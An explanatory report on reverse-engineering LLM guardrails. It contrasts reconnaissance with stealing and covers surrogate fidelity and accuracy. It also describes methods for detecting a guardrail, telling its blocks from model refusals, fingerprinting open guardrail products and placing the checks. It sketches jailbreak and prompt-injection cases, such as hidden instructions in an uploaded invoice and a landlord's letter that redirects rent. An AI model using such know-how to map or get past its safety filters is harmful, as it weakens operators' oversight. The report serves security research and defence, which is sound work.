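# Why adversaries reverse-engineer LLM guardrails: reconnaissance and stealing

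## What a guardrail is and what an outsider can see of it

In a service built on a large language model (LLM), a guardrail is a component outside the model that checks users' inputs or the model's replies against a policy and blocks or changes whatever violates it. The policy is a set of rules on what to allow and what to block. Some rules cover general harms, such as incitement to violence, and others reflect the business of the company that runs the service. The company usually keeps the rules and the software that applies them secret, so users see only the replies. Reverse-engineering a guardrail means inferring its rules or design from those replies, or training a copy that makes the same decisions.

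Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, presented what they call the first study of reverse-engineering attacks on LLM guardrails. They name two motives: reconnaissance, which is learning about a guardrail to attack the system later, and stealing, which is copying the guardrail for the value of the copy. An adversary's success at either depends on how much the system's replies reveal about the guardrail, which in turn depends on how the system assembles each reply.

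### From request to reply

The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a guardrail that other companies can place around the models they use. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first checks the user's request against all the configured policies in parallel. If the request violates one, the user gets a blocked message that the operator wrote beforehand, and the system discards the model's work. If the request passes, the guardrail checks the model's response in the same way. If the response violates a policy, the user gets either another prewritten message or the response with sensitive details masked. A response that passes reaches the user unaltered. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the same arrangement in general terms, with a checkpoint before the model, after it or both, and a stock refusal that replaces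 whatever the checkpoint stops.

Yao and colleagues put the output half of this into symbols. The model is a function f with parameters θ, the numbers it acquired in training. Given a request x, it produces a draft y = f(x; θ). The guardrail is a second function, g, with parameters φ of its own, and it turns the draft into the visible reply z:

z = g(f(x; θ); φ)

The paper writes the request, draft and reply as sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM handles; this report uses single letters for brevity. The guardrail g enforces a set of policy rules R = {r₁, r₂, …, rₙ}, each a criterion for permissible content. To make a draft comply with R, the guardrail may mask tokens, replace a passage or reject the whole text.

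R is what the operator wants, and φ is the machinery that approximates it. AWS, for example, periodically updates the models underneath its filters without any action by the customer, so φ can change while the customer's rules stay the same.

The formula has no check on the request itself. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, a paper on identifying which guardrail a service uses, do include one: an input guardrail labels x safe or unsafe, and the unsafe label ends the process before the model handles the request. If h stands for that check and b for the operator's blocked message, the whole system is:

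- z = b, when h(x) = unsafe
- z = g(f(x; θ); φ), when h(x) = safe

An outsider chooses x and reads z, and has to infer everything between them. The draft y may already be a refusal, because the model can decline a request on its own. Some output guardrails also judge the draft together with the request that led to it, so their g depends on x as well as y. Wang and colleagues give Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail model, as an example.

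### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrails apply fixed rules, such as lists of forbidden words or patterns that recognise a phone number or an email address. The word filters described in AWS's *Create your guardrail* work by exact match. Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but Wang and colleagues point out that they fail on anything that departs from the expected pattern.

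Trained classifiers learn the boundary between allowed and disallowed content from labelled examples. They range from small statistical models to full language models with extra training for the task. Examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, describes as typically trained on a fixed set of risk categories. This training builds in the policy, so an operator with unusual rules has to retrain the classifier or add another check alongside it.

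A newer kind of guardrail is a language model that reads a written safety policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. In the set-up of *CourtGuard* (2026), the guardrail receives the policy in one part of its input and the user's prompt with the response to it in another, and it returns some reasoning followed by a verdict. The operator can change the policy by editing the text, without retraining the guardrail.

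However, a guardrail may not follow its written policy. *LPG* (2026) reports tests of fast guardrails of this kind, which give a verdict without reasoning first. Reordering the rules changed their accuracy by up to 7.4 points. When the experimenters deleted the one rule that an unsafe text had broken, the verdict stayed "unsafe". An adversary who learns either a guardrail's written rules or its decisions therefore cannot be sure of the other.

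Real products combine these kinds. A single AWS guardrail can hold word filters, filters for sensitive information, general content filters and a list of topics the operator wants to avoid. Some operators also use probes in production (Karne, 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*). Probes are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations instead of its text. They are a borderline case under the definition because they are separate components but take their input from inside the model.

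Safety alignment is a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, acquired in training, for example from human ratings of its answers. It resides in θ, so it is not a separate component that can be removed. Yao and colleagues count alignment as one type of guardrail, while Yang and colleagues distinguish this internal tendency from the external component. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a copy trained on a service's replies learns from f and g at once, and calling both a "guardrail" makes it hard to ask which of them the copy resembles.

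### What a bank's customer sees

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant. A general-purpose model with ordinary safety alignment writes the answers, and a guardrail enforces 20 rules set by the bank. The rules forbid, for example, giving investment advice, disclosing other customers' data and promising that the bank will approve a loan. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses a similar example, a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. AWS lets an operator define up to 30 denied topics, each with a definition of at most 200 characters and up to five sample phrases.

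The bank checks both requests and drafts, and it has chosen one blocked message for both. Three customers get a refusal:

| Who would refuse | The request | Inside the system | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail only | Whether to move savings into a share fund | The input check finds a request for investment advice and stops it | "Sorry, I can't help with that. Please call us or visit a branch." |
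| The model only | Help with a letter meant to frighten a neighbour | None of the 20 rules applies; the model drafts a refusal and the output check passes it | "I won't help frighten your neighbour, but I could help you write a polite complaint." |
| Both | The balance of another customer's account | The input check stops the request, so the model's refusal never reaches the screen | "Sorry, I can't help with that. Please call us or visit a branch." |

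Which safeguard a customer sees depends partly on where the check sits. The customer who asked about the share fund and the one who asked about someone else's balance read the same message, and neither can tell from it that the model would have refused the second request anyway. If the bank checked only the model's drafts, the model would write its own refusal to disclose the balance, the output check would find no customer data in it, and the customer would read the model's wording.

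Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, could separate guardrail blocks from model refusals exactly, because they ran the guarded systems themselves and knew the exact wording of the guardrail's canned message. They put one text guardrail in front of two models and sent harmful requests in disguised form. The guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests, and the models themselves refused another 34 to 44, so the models stopped more requests than the guardrail did. An outsider does not start out knowing the canned message, and Hackett and Garraghan (2026) report in *Behind the Refusal* that researchers who test live systems often struggle to tell a block from a refusal.

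The guardrail and the model's alignment can be expected to overlap on plainly harmful requests. Karne tested seven monitors, including guardrail models and probes, on 647 harmful requests, and each was 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refuses as one it answers. Less overlap is likely on the bank's business rules. Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to avoid the subject of share funds, so a refusal on that subject suggests that the guardrail blocked the request. But a bank may also write "no investment advice" into its standing instructions to the model, and then the model declines because of those instructions rather than the guardrail or alignment.

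A guardrail can intervene without refusing. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an operator can have the guardrail replace a name or an email address with a tag and let the rest of the reply through. The customer can then infer fairly precisely what kind of detail was removed. The operator can also choose a detect mode that records a violation but changes nothing, so the customer sees an ordinary answer and learns nothing about the rule.

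Some services reveal more, by design or as a side effect. When a reply appears on the screen piece by piece, the output check may come too late to block the first pieces. The product described in Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* releases text in batches, and if the guardrail blocks one, the earlier batches stay visible, followed by a notice of the block. The reader can then tell that the output check acted and roughly where. Programmers who call a service directly can get more detail. The sample response in Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints* gives the category of the violation (violence) and shows that the input, not the output, triggered the block. The optional trace in AWS's *Test your guardrail* shows which content the guardrail blocked and why. These details go to the company that builds the application, so the bank's customers see them only if the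 bank passes them on.

### Access and attacks

Security researchers describe such differences in terms of access. Black-box access means being able to send requests and read replies without seeing code, weights or rules. White-box access means seeing all of a component's weights, code and rules. The term "black-box" covers settings that reveal different amounts. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of how to estimate whether a guardrail's decision is right, treats guardrails as black boxes even though each decision, safe or unsafe, is visible. In the setting of Yao and colleagues, the adversary sees only the final reply. When decisions are visible, every query gives a clean example of what the guardrail does, whereas the bank's customer must first work out whether the guardrail did anything at all.

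A jailbreak, one of two kinds of attack that come up often in this literature, is a request written to make a system produce what its policy forbids. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model still produces harmful content. In the symbols above, h has to label x safe, g has to let the draft through, and the z that arrives has to be harmful. A jailbreak therefore fails if it gets past the bank's guardrail but the model refuses, or if the model complies but the output check blocks the response.

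Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The text does not have to come from the person in the conversation. If the bank's assistant can open documents, an attacker might hide instructions in an invoice that a customer uploads. The model may then do something the policy forbids, or it may give a reply that breaks none of the 20 rules but serves the attacker, such as a wrong account number for a payment.

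### The threat model of Yao and colleagues

A threat model describes who the attacker is, why they attack, what access they have, and what the defender can do. It specifies the conditions under which a security claim holds. For example, a guardrail that is safe from a customer with a chat window might still be easy to bypass for an employee with a copy of the code.

Yao and colleagues describe an outsider who targets the guardrail of a commercial LLM system such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek (the victim guardrail). In reconnaissance, the outsider tries to infer the guardrail's structure, how it enforces decisions, and its policy rules. According to the paper, this provides "a white-box understanding" that makes later jailbreaks and prompt injections easier. "White-box" is a strong term for this, because someone who has inferred all 20 of the bank's rules still lacks the weights and code that apply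 them. In stealing, the outsider builds a surrogate guardrail, a model that imitates the victim's decisions. In Yao and colleagues' view, the operator then loses the privacy of its rule set and the intellectual property in the design.

The adversary can only send queries and read the final replies. It cannot see the parameters θ and φ, the rules R or the architecture. It may also use public datasets to help train the surrogate. The defender keeps the model and the guardrail in a closed environment, may audit queries for signs of misuse, and may deny service to clients it identifies as adversaries.

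Building a surrogate from a system's replies is called extraction, and the result can be scored on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is how often a guardrail's decisions are correct under the intended policy. Fidelity is how often the surrogate's decisions match the victim's, including its mistakes. If the bank's guardrail wrongly blocks questions about the interest on an ordinary savings account, a surrogate that also blocks them has higher fidelity but lower accuracy. A thief who wants a good filter to sell would prefer accuracy, but an attacker who wants to rehearse against the bank needs fidelity, because attacks prepared on the surrogate must also succeed against the victim, which is called transfer.

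The threat model doesn't limit the number of queries or specify how many an audit would allow before the defender cuts the client off. It covers both a curious customer with a few hours to spare and a firm with thousands of accounts, though their chances against the bank's 20 rules differ greatly.

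## Stealing and reconnaissance as two different motives

The distinction between stealing and reconnaissance comes from research on copying image classifiers and similar models. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used it to sort the people who might want to copy a model that a company offers online.

Adversaries who steal a model do it for economic gain. The owner has paid to collect data, find a good design and train the model, and a thief who copies it avoids much of that expense. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 340-million-parameter model trained on hardware costing $61,000, and they add that searching for a design often costs more than the final training.

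Reconnaissance adversaries want the copy so they can prepare later attacks on the original. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier err. Another is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Both are easier with white-box access, which the adversary has to the copy but not to the original.

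Both adversaries therefore build a surrogate, but they need different things from it.

### From exact copy to task accuracy

Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible goals from the strictest to the loosest. Their definitions carry over to a guardrail if v(x) is the victim's decision on a request x, s(x) is the surrogate's decision, and t is the correct decision under the intended policy:

- **Exact copy:** s has the same architecture as v and the same parameters, φₛ = φᵥ.
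- **Functional equivalence:** s(x) = v(x) for every possible x.
- **Fidelity:** make Pr[s(x) = v(x)] as high as possible, for requests x from a chosen distribution.
- **Task accuracy:** make Pr[s(x) = t] as high as possible, for pairs (x, t) from the distribution of the real task.

An attacker can't determine the exact weights of a typical neural network from its replies alone. With ReLU neurons, a common type, multiplying the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights leading out of it by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Many different networks therefore give identical replies, and an attacker can't use queries to tell them apart. At most, the attacker can get a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output for every input, and for some networks even that takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width.

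Fidelity requires the surrogate to agree with the guardrail on a share of the requests that matter to the adversary, rather than on every possible request. Which requests matter depends on the planned attack. Membership inference requires agreement on natural data, including unusual records, while an attack with adversarial examples requires agreement on altered inputs. A surrogate for the bank's guardrail may match it well on customers' everyday questions but poorly on disguised requests for forbidden content.

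Jagielski and colleagues measured a difference of this kind on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They repeatedly trained copies on the same labels, varying only the randomness of training. The copies agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 67.1% of adversarial examples. Even the 93.4% is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy on the test images was about 90%, and two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases.

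Task accuracy is the easiest of the four goals to achieve because the surrogate doesn't have to reproduce the victim's mistakes, but it is harder to measure than fidelity. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, points out that measuring fidelity requires no correct labels. The attacker can compare the surrogate's decisions with the victim's on any data, whereas measuring accuracy requires someone who knows the right answers. An outsider who can recognise the bank's blocks can therefore estimate a surrogate's fidelity, but can't calculate its accuracy under the 20 rules without knowing them.

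Operators can confuse the two measures as well. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, compares the decisions of the active policy with those of a "shadow" policy. Disagreements between them show which cases to investigate, but measuring error rates requires examples with known labels, because the active policy may be the one that is wrong.

### A hundred requests to the bank

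Suppose someone tries 100 requests on the bank's guardrail, and 40 of them break the bank's rules. The guardrail blocks 30 of the 40 and lets 10 through. It also blocks 6 of the 60 harmless requests. It is right in 30 + 54 = 84 cases, so its accuracy is 84%. Three outsiders then build copies with different strengths:

| | Forbidden requests blocked | Forbidden requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's 10 gaps repeated |
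|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 30 | 10 | 6 | 84% | | |
| Copy A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 84% | 0 |
| Copy B | 32 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 96% | 8 |
| Copy C | 30 | 10 | 6 | 84% | 68% | 0 |

Copy A decides every case correctly. It differs from the victim only in the 16 cases the victim gets wrong, so its fidelity is 84%. A is the best product of the three, and better than the original. But an attacker who rehearses on A finds no forbidden request that gets through, so the attacker learns nothing about where the bank's guardrail is weak.

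Copy B disagrees with the victim in only four cases. It blocks two forbidden requests that the victim misses and two harmless ones that the victim allows. It is no more accurate than the victim, but it is a much better map of the victim's gaps. All eight forbidden requests that B lets through would also get past the victim. If the four disagreements fell elsewhere, the map would be somewhat worse. B might repeat only six of the victim's ten gaps, or show up to four that the victim doesn't have, but it would still repeat most of the real ones.

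Copy C has the same totals as the victim but makes none of the same mistakes. It blocks the ten forbidden requests that the victim misses and misses ten that the victim blocks. It also wrongly blocks six harmless requests that the victim allows. An attacker who trusted C would send the bank ten requests that the bank will block. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* makes the more general point that equal accuracy can be a coincidence, and that two models with the same score may still decide individual cases differently.

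High fidelity can also mislead. A copy that never blocks anything agrees with the victim in the 64 cases that the victim allows, so its fidelity is 64% although it has learned nothing. Its fidelity would be higher if blocks were rarer. If the bank's guardrail blocked only 4 of every 100 requests in ordinary traffic, this copy would reach 96%, the same as B. A fidelity score therefore means little without knowing how many of the test requests the victim blocked.

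Transfer matters most to an attacker. The 2022 survey defines this third measure, alongside accuracy and fidelity, as the share of adversarial examples made for the copy that also fool the original. Fidelity helps because a copy with its boundary in the same place shares more of the original's weaknesses. But the clothing experiment showed that a copy can agree with the original much more often on ordinary inputs than on the inputs an attacker would use.

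### How the meaning changed

Several later papers kept the 2019 scheme. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, speak of "theft-motivated" and "reconnaissance-motivated" extraction. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adds that a reconnaissance adversary with a surrogate can prepare an attack on it without sending the victim queries that its owner might detect. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021), in *HODA*, a paper on detecting extraction, use the words "stealing and reconnaissance" for two reasons to build a surrogate. The stealer maximises the surrogate's accuracy, and the reconnaissance adversary maximises its fidelity.

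Yao and colleagues use the same two words differently. By reconnaissance they mean inferring how the guardrail works and what its rules are, which may involve no training. They count building a surrogate as stealing, so the high-fidelity copy that defined reconnaissance in 2019 is now the product of stealing. They don't cite Jagielski and colleagues or comment on the change, so it may not be deliberate.

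The new kind of reconnaissance deserves its own term because a guardrail enforces rules that people can state in ordinary language. Someone who discovers that a bank's guardrail forbids investment advice has learned something useful, even without a model that reproduces its decisions. An image classifier that distinguishes shirts from shoes has no comparable list of rules to discover.

However, other researchers count this kind of inference as extraction or stealing. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* divides model stealing into two branches, one of which is the theft of exact properties such as a network's architecture or training settings. It also lists "reverse-engineering attack" as another name for model stealing, and "extraction accuracy" as another name for fidelity. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that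 extraction attacks aim to infer a model's properties, which covers both learning about the model and copying it. The older split by purpose is also still in use. *RADEP* (2025), which proposes a defence against extraction, distinguishes attackers who want to stop paying for access from those who are preparing further attacks, and scores copies on both accuracy and fidelity.

Yao and colleagues also define their two motives in different terms. They say reconnaissance is for later attacks, but for stealing they describe only the harm to the owner, not what the adversary gains. The 2019 definition includes a purpose, economic gain. Without one, "stealing" describes a method that people with quite different motives might use.

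### When one surrogate serves both purposes

Yao and colleagues judge their surrogates by how toxic their output is, how well their values match the victim's, and how accurately they separate harmful from benign requests. The first and third measures would interest a thief, while the second is closer to what an attacker needs. This raises the question of whether the two motives still lead to different results.

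High fidelity often brings high accuracy, because a faithful copy of a good guardrail is itself a good guardrail. When the only decisions are "allow" and "block", the copy's accuracy can't differ from the victim's by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. Copy B's fidelity of 96% therefore guarantees an accuracy between 80% and 88%, whichever four cases it disagrees on. A copy's accuracy puts a weaker limit on its fidelity, as copy C shows.

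Accuracy and fidelity were also close in experiments on image classifiers. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues copied two victims with 50,000 queries each. The queries were pictures from a public dataset similar to the victims' own, and the victims returned full probability scores. The first victim was 94.4% accurate, and its copy reached 78.9% accuracy and 80.2% fidelity. The second was 76.4% accurate, and its copy reached 60.4% accuracy and 64.9% fidelity. The gap between the copy's accuracy and fidelity grew from 1.3 points to 4.5, which makes sense because a less accurate victim has more mistakes for a copy to share. A guardrail is likely to make more errors on disguised requests than on plain ones, so the gap there could be wider still.

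Because these copies learned from the victim's own answers, training naturally aims for fidelity, and the copies are accurate to the extent that the victim is right. What the adversary does next depends on its motive. A thief with copy B would find and correct its errors, making B more like A. An attacker would keep the errors because they are valuable to it. If the bank then repaired its ten gaps, the thief's product would work as well as before, but the attacker's record of them would be out of date.

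An adversary can have both motives. A criminal group might sell copies of a surrogate and also use it to prepare attacks on the bank. The distinction is still useful because each motive calls for different evidence. A researcher has to test the surrogate against correct labels to show that it is worth stealing, and has to test whether the victim shares its weaknesses to show that it helps an attacker.

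### Motive, method and harm

Some cases are hard to classify because "stealing" and "reconnaissance" can each refer to what someone wants, what they do, or what others lose as a result.

The easiest case to classify is a rival who trains a copy of the bank's filter and sells it. The rival extracts the filter for profit and harms the owner's intellectual property, so this is stealing under both the 2019 and the 2025 definitions. But if the product resembles copy B, every buyer can also use it to find gaps in the bank's filter. The rival may then make jailbreaks easier for others without intending to.

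The case is harder to classify if the rival trains no surrogate but works out the 20 rules from the bank's replies and writes a competing guardrail around them. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* describes a similar thief, who takes only a novel architecture and uses it for another task. Under Yao and colleagues' definitions, inferring the rules is reconnaissance. But this rival plans no attack, and its motive fits stealing, under which they list the loss of the rules' privacy as a harm.

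An attacker who only wants to know which product the bank has installed presents the opposite difficulty, because the 2025 definition of reconnaissance covers this case well but the 2019 scheme does not include it as a goal. Yang and colleagues study this kind of identification, in which the attacker tries to establish whether a system contains a particular guardrail or a modified version of it. Jagielski and colleagues instead treat knowledge of the victim's architecture as something an adversary may already have when extraction begins.

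If the product is open source, the attacker can download it and study it with white-box access. Yang and colleagues report that one such guardrail, LlamaGuard3, had 335,571 downloads in March 2025. This is not theft, because the maker gives the model away. The risk falls on the bank, although the attacker's copy may differ from the bank's version if the bank has trained it further or added its own rules.

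An auditor may use the same methods as an attacker for the opposite purpose. Hackett and Garraghan use the term "guardrail reconnaissance" for their procedure for detecting and profiling a guardrail, which involves no surrogate. They developed it for researchers who imitate adversaries to test live systems. Because they use the term for a method, it applies to both security testers and criminals. If reconnaissance has to serve a later attack on the system, the tester's work does not count as reconnaissance, even though the technique is the same.

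Auditors also build surrogates. Aïvodji and colleagues describe a family of explanation methods that approximate an opaque model as faithfully as possible with a simple one, such as a decision tree. Auditors, like attackers, want high fidelity because a faithful copy preserves the model's mistakes. But even a high-fidelity copy can mislead. The same paper cites work in which a dishonest company could produce simple models that agreed closely with an unfair one yet looked fairer, then present them as evidence of fairness. An auditor who accepted copy B from the bank would likewise see only eight of the ten gaps.

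In the last case, the bank has blocked a customer's harmless question, and the customer wants to know why. The customer isn't trying to attack or copy anything, and asks for a reason instead of probing for one. Still, the answer may be as useful to an adversary as to the customer. Aïvodji and colleagues studied counterfactual explanations, which show someone the changes that would have led to a different decision, such as approval of a loan. They showed that an adversary can use such explanations to build copies of a model with high fidelity and accuracy, even with few queries. In their account, the European Union's data-protection law requires an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects a person, so a company can't always protect its model by withholding explanations.

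*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same conflict for guardrails that check an AI agent's actions. In its example, a tenant asks an agent to adjust the rent payment to match a letter from the landlord. An attacker has added a line to the letter that redirects the money to another account, and the guardrail stops the payment. If the guardrail gives a fixed refusal, the tenant's legitimate change is lost. If it explains that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker learns what to forge. A better message states which account received the previous payment and that the tenant asked to change only the amount.

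The problem also appeared in their tests, where the attacker could read the guardrail's messages. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guardrail was silent and 39.3% of the time when it explained its decisions according to hand-written disclosure rules.

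## What reconnaissance can establish about a hidden guardrail

An adversary who gets no explanation from a guardrail has to infer how it works from its effects. Someone preparing to attack the bank might want to know whether it has a guardrail, whether a given refusal came from the guardrail or the model, which product the bank installed, whether that product checks requests or replies, which subjects it covers and what its rules are. In laboratory tests, outsiders have answered the earlier of these questions almost without error. There is much less evidence that they can recover the rules.

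### Whether a guardrail exists

If the bank has no guardrail, an attacker only has to overcome the model's safety alignment. Hackett and Garraghan point out that the techniques for bypassing a guardrail can differ substantially from those for bypassing alignment, so an attacker who doesn't know which defence is blocking a request may keep revising it to get past the wrong one.

Researchers tested whether someone with black-box access and no prior knowledge of a system could detect a guardrail in it. They combined nine guardrails, six ways of returning a block and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to make 162 guarded systems, and added a control without a guardrail. Each run used 10 harmless prompts to establish the system's normal behaviour and 30 malicious ones, split equally between prompt injection, jailbreaks and toxic content. A statistical test then checked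 whether behaviour on the malicious prompts differed from normal by more than chance would explain. The signals were changes in HTTP codes and headers, repeated wording in the replies, and response times, which were the least reliable.

The method detected the guardrail in 100% of the guarded systems and raised no false alarm on the control. Two simpler methods did worse. One used only HTTP signals and was right 67% of the time, because some ways of blocking don't show up in those signals. The other used a language model to judge the text of the replies and reached 86%, but it also reported a guardrail in 33% of the unguarded cases.

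The absence of false alarms is more informative than the 100%. If the control was one unguarded system for each of the three models, someone who always answered "there is a guardrail" would have been right in 162 of 165 cases, or 98%. Only the unguarded systems can show that a method does better than this guess, and three would be a small sample. The guarded systems are also less varied than 162 different guardrails would be, since each guardrail appears in 18 of them.

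Hackett and Garraghan did the work for Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, together with Lancaster University. Mindgard recommends including reconnaissance in security tests, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Replication by an unconnected group would make the finding more convincing.

### Whether the guardrail or the model refused

An attacker can know that the bank has a guardrail without knowing which refusals came from it. If the attacker mistakes the model's own refusals for the guardrail's, they will infer rules that the bank never wrote.

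Hackett and Garraghan's method records what a block looks like in the system under test and uses that profile to classify later refusals. On 100 prompts that it had not seen before, it told guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the refusals labelled "guardrail" that really came from the guardrail, and recall is the share of the guardrail's blocks that the method found:

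F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an attacker collects 100 refusals from the bank, and the guardrail produced 50 of them. If the attacker labels 50 refusals as blocks and is right about 49, precision and recall are both 49/50, so F1 is 98%. If the attacker labels 52 as blocks, including all 50 real ones, precision falls to 96% and recall rises to 100%, but F1 is still 98%. F1 therefore doesn't show whether the errors are missed blocks or false ones.

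The method's performance also varied by product. It separated blocks from refusals perfectly for five of the nine guardrails. If the overall average weights all nine equally, the other four averaged between 95% and 96%.

Zhang and colleagues show how misleading refusals can be when nobody separates them. They calculated the guardrail's own share of the refusals:

share = guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

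The middle row below is the setting from the first section. For the other two, they kept the guardrail, the two models and the set of harmful requests the same, and changed only what the guardrail read:

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder text, because the request itself was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
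| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in a running service, because only the experimenter knows the plain request behind the disguise. The other two rows can occur, and the attacker chooses between them.

In another comparison, closer to what an outsider sees, they placed two different guardrails in front of the same model and sent the harmful requests as images. The system refused all 100 requests with a guardrail that can read images and 91 with one that reads only text. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the text-only guardrail produced none of the 91, which all came from the model. Someone counting refusals would wrongly conclude that the two guardrails were about equally strict. An adversary who trained a surrogate on those 91 refusals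 would copy the model's alignment and learn nothing about the guardrail.

The share attributes refusals to the guardrail or the model, but it doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevented. A system can be safe even if its guardrail does nothing, as long as the model refuses harmful requests.

A hosted model can add another source of refusals, because its vendor may run its own filter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies to 82% to 93% of one type of disguised request to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran the main attribution experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly to exclude such filters. If the bank rents its model from a vendor, an outsider may have to work out whether a refusal came from the bank's guardrail, the vendor's filter or the model's alignment.

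The model and the components around it may also enforce the same policy. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models treat the question of Taiwan's sovereignty, discusses the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which avoids politically sensitive questions in several languages. Models distilled from R1, meaning trained on its outputs, avoid them too. This suggests that at least part of the behaviour comes from training rather than from a filter around the hosted service. When a model is open, an outsider can run it without the hosted service and compare the two. The bank's attacker would first have to find out which model the bank uses, and their copy would still lack the bank's standing instructions.

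### Which product it is

Attackers have a practical reason to identify the product: if it is open, they can download it.

Yang and colleagues' test checks for one candidate guardrail at a time. The tester first uses a downloaded copy of the candidate to find harmless prompts that it wrongly flags as unsafe but that other guardrails and models accept. If the hidden system refuses the same prompts, it probably contains the candidate.

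The result is a match score. Let r be the share of these prompts that the hidden system refuses, and c the share that the candidate itself refuses. With the settings used in the experiments,

match score = (min(r, c) / c)²

and the test reports the candidate as present when the score is above 0.5. Since the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71, the system has to refuse the prompts at least 71% as often as the candidate does. If the candidate refuses 49 of 50 prompts, for example, the system has to refuse at least 35.

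Yang and colleagues tested four open candidates: WildGuard and three generations of LlamaGuard. They built eleven systems with Llama 3.1 and eleven with GPT-4o. In each set, one system had no guardrail and the other ten each had a different one. When the guardrail checked the input, the test classified every system correctly for all four candidates. It also detected modified versions of LlamaGuard. AegisDefensive and AegisPermissive were made by training LlamaGuard further, and systems containing them scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the LlamaGuard test.

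The test depends on finding mistakes that only the candidate guardrail makes. When the experimenters removed the step that keeps other guardrails from reacting, a system containing WildGuard refused 86% of the prompts prepared for LlamaGuard3, close to LlamaGuard3's own 98%. The test would then have misidentified WildGuard as LlamaGuard3.

Yang and colleagues published the revised paper in July 2026 in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. It excludes rule-based filters and general-purpose models instructed to moderate, and it describes identifying a closed, proprietary guardrail as a harder problem. If the bank's system matches none of the four candidates, the attacker learns only that the bank uses a different guardrail or none.

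### Why identification can replace extraction

An adversary who identifies an open guardrail can download the original instead of approximating it through extraction. If the bank uses the guardrail unmodified, the download is an exact copy, the top level in Jagielski and colleagues' ranking. Queries alone can't produce such a copy of a typical neural network. The adversary doesn't have to train anything, and can test requests on the copy without contacting the bank again.

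Downloading the original LlamaGuard helps an adversary less if the bank has modified its copy. A score of 0.81 on Yang and colleagues' test means that the system refused the prepared prompts 90% as often as the original. But the testers chose those prompts because the original makes unusual mistakes on them, so the score doesn't show how often the two would agree on customers' questions. An adversary who finds signs that the bank's version derives from LlamaGuard could start from the original but would still have to learn where the two differ. Sometimes the modified version is also public, as with AegisPermissive, which had more than a million downloads.

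Knowing which guardrail an operator uses also doesn't reveal its settings. Two companies can install the same classifier and choose different thresholds for blocking. If the guardrail reads a written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, the adversary can download the model but not the operator's policy. In the earlier notation, the adversary would have φ but not R, so the bank's 20 rules would remain secret even if everyone knew which product enforced them.

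Yang and colleagues suggest that a guardrail's owner could use the same test to check whether another company is using the guardrail in its service without permission.

### Where the guardrail sits

An attacker who knows whether the bank checks requests, replies or both knows which text has to look acceptable.

Yang and colleagues used separate tests for input and output guardrails. The output test also classified every system correctly, but by smaller margins. An output guardrail checks only the model's reply, so the model has to repeat the test text nearly unchanged, which is why results differed slightly between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Related products were harder to tell apart on the output test too. A system containing LlamaGuard3 scored 0.22 on the input test for LlamaGuard2 and 0.44 on the output test, close to the 0.5 threshold at which it would have been misidentified as LlamaGuard2.

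Real services may use one guardrail product for requests and another for replies, so Yang and colleagues built 36 more systems to cover every combination of five guardrails or none on requests and the same six options on replies. Both tests were right for all 36.

Research on censorship provides evidence from commercial services. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, traditional Chinese and simplified Chinese. In March 2025, they put each version to every service five times, for a total of 6,000 tests.

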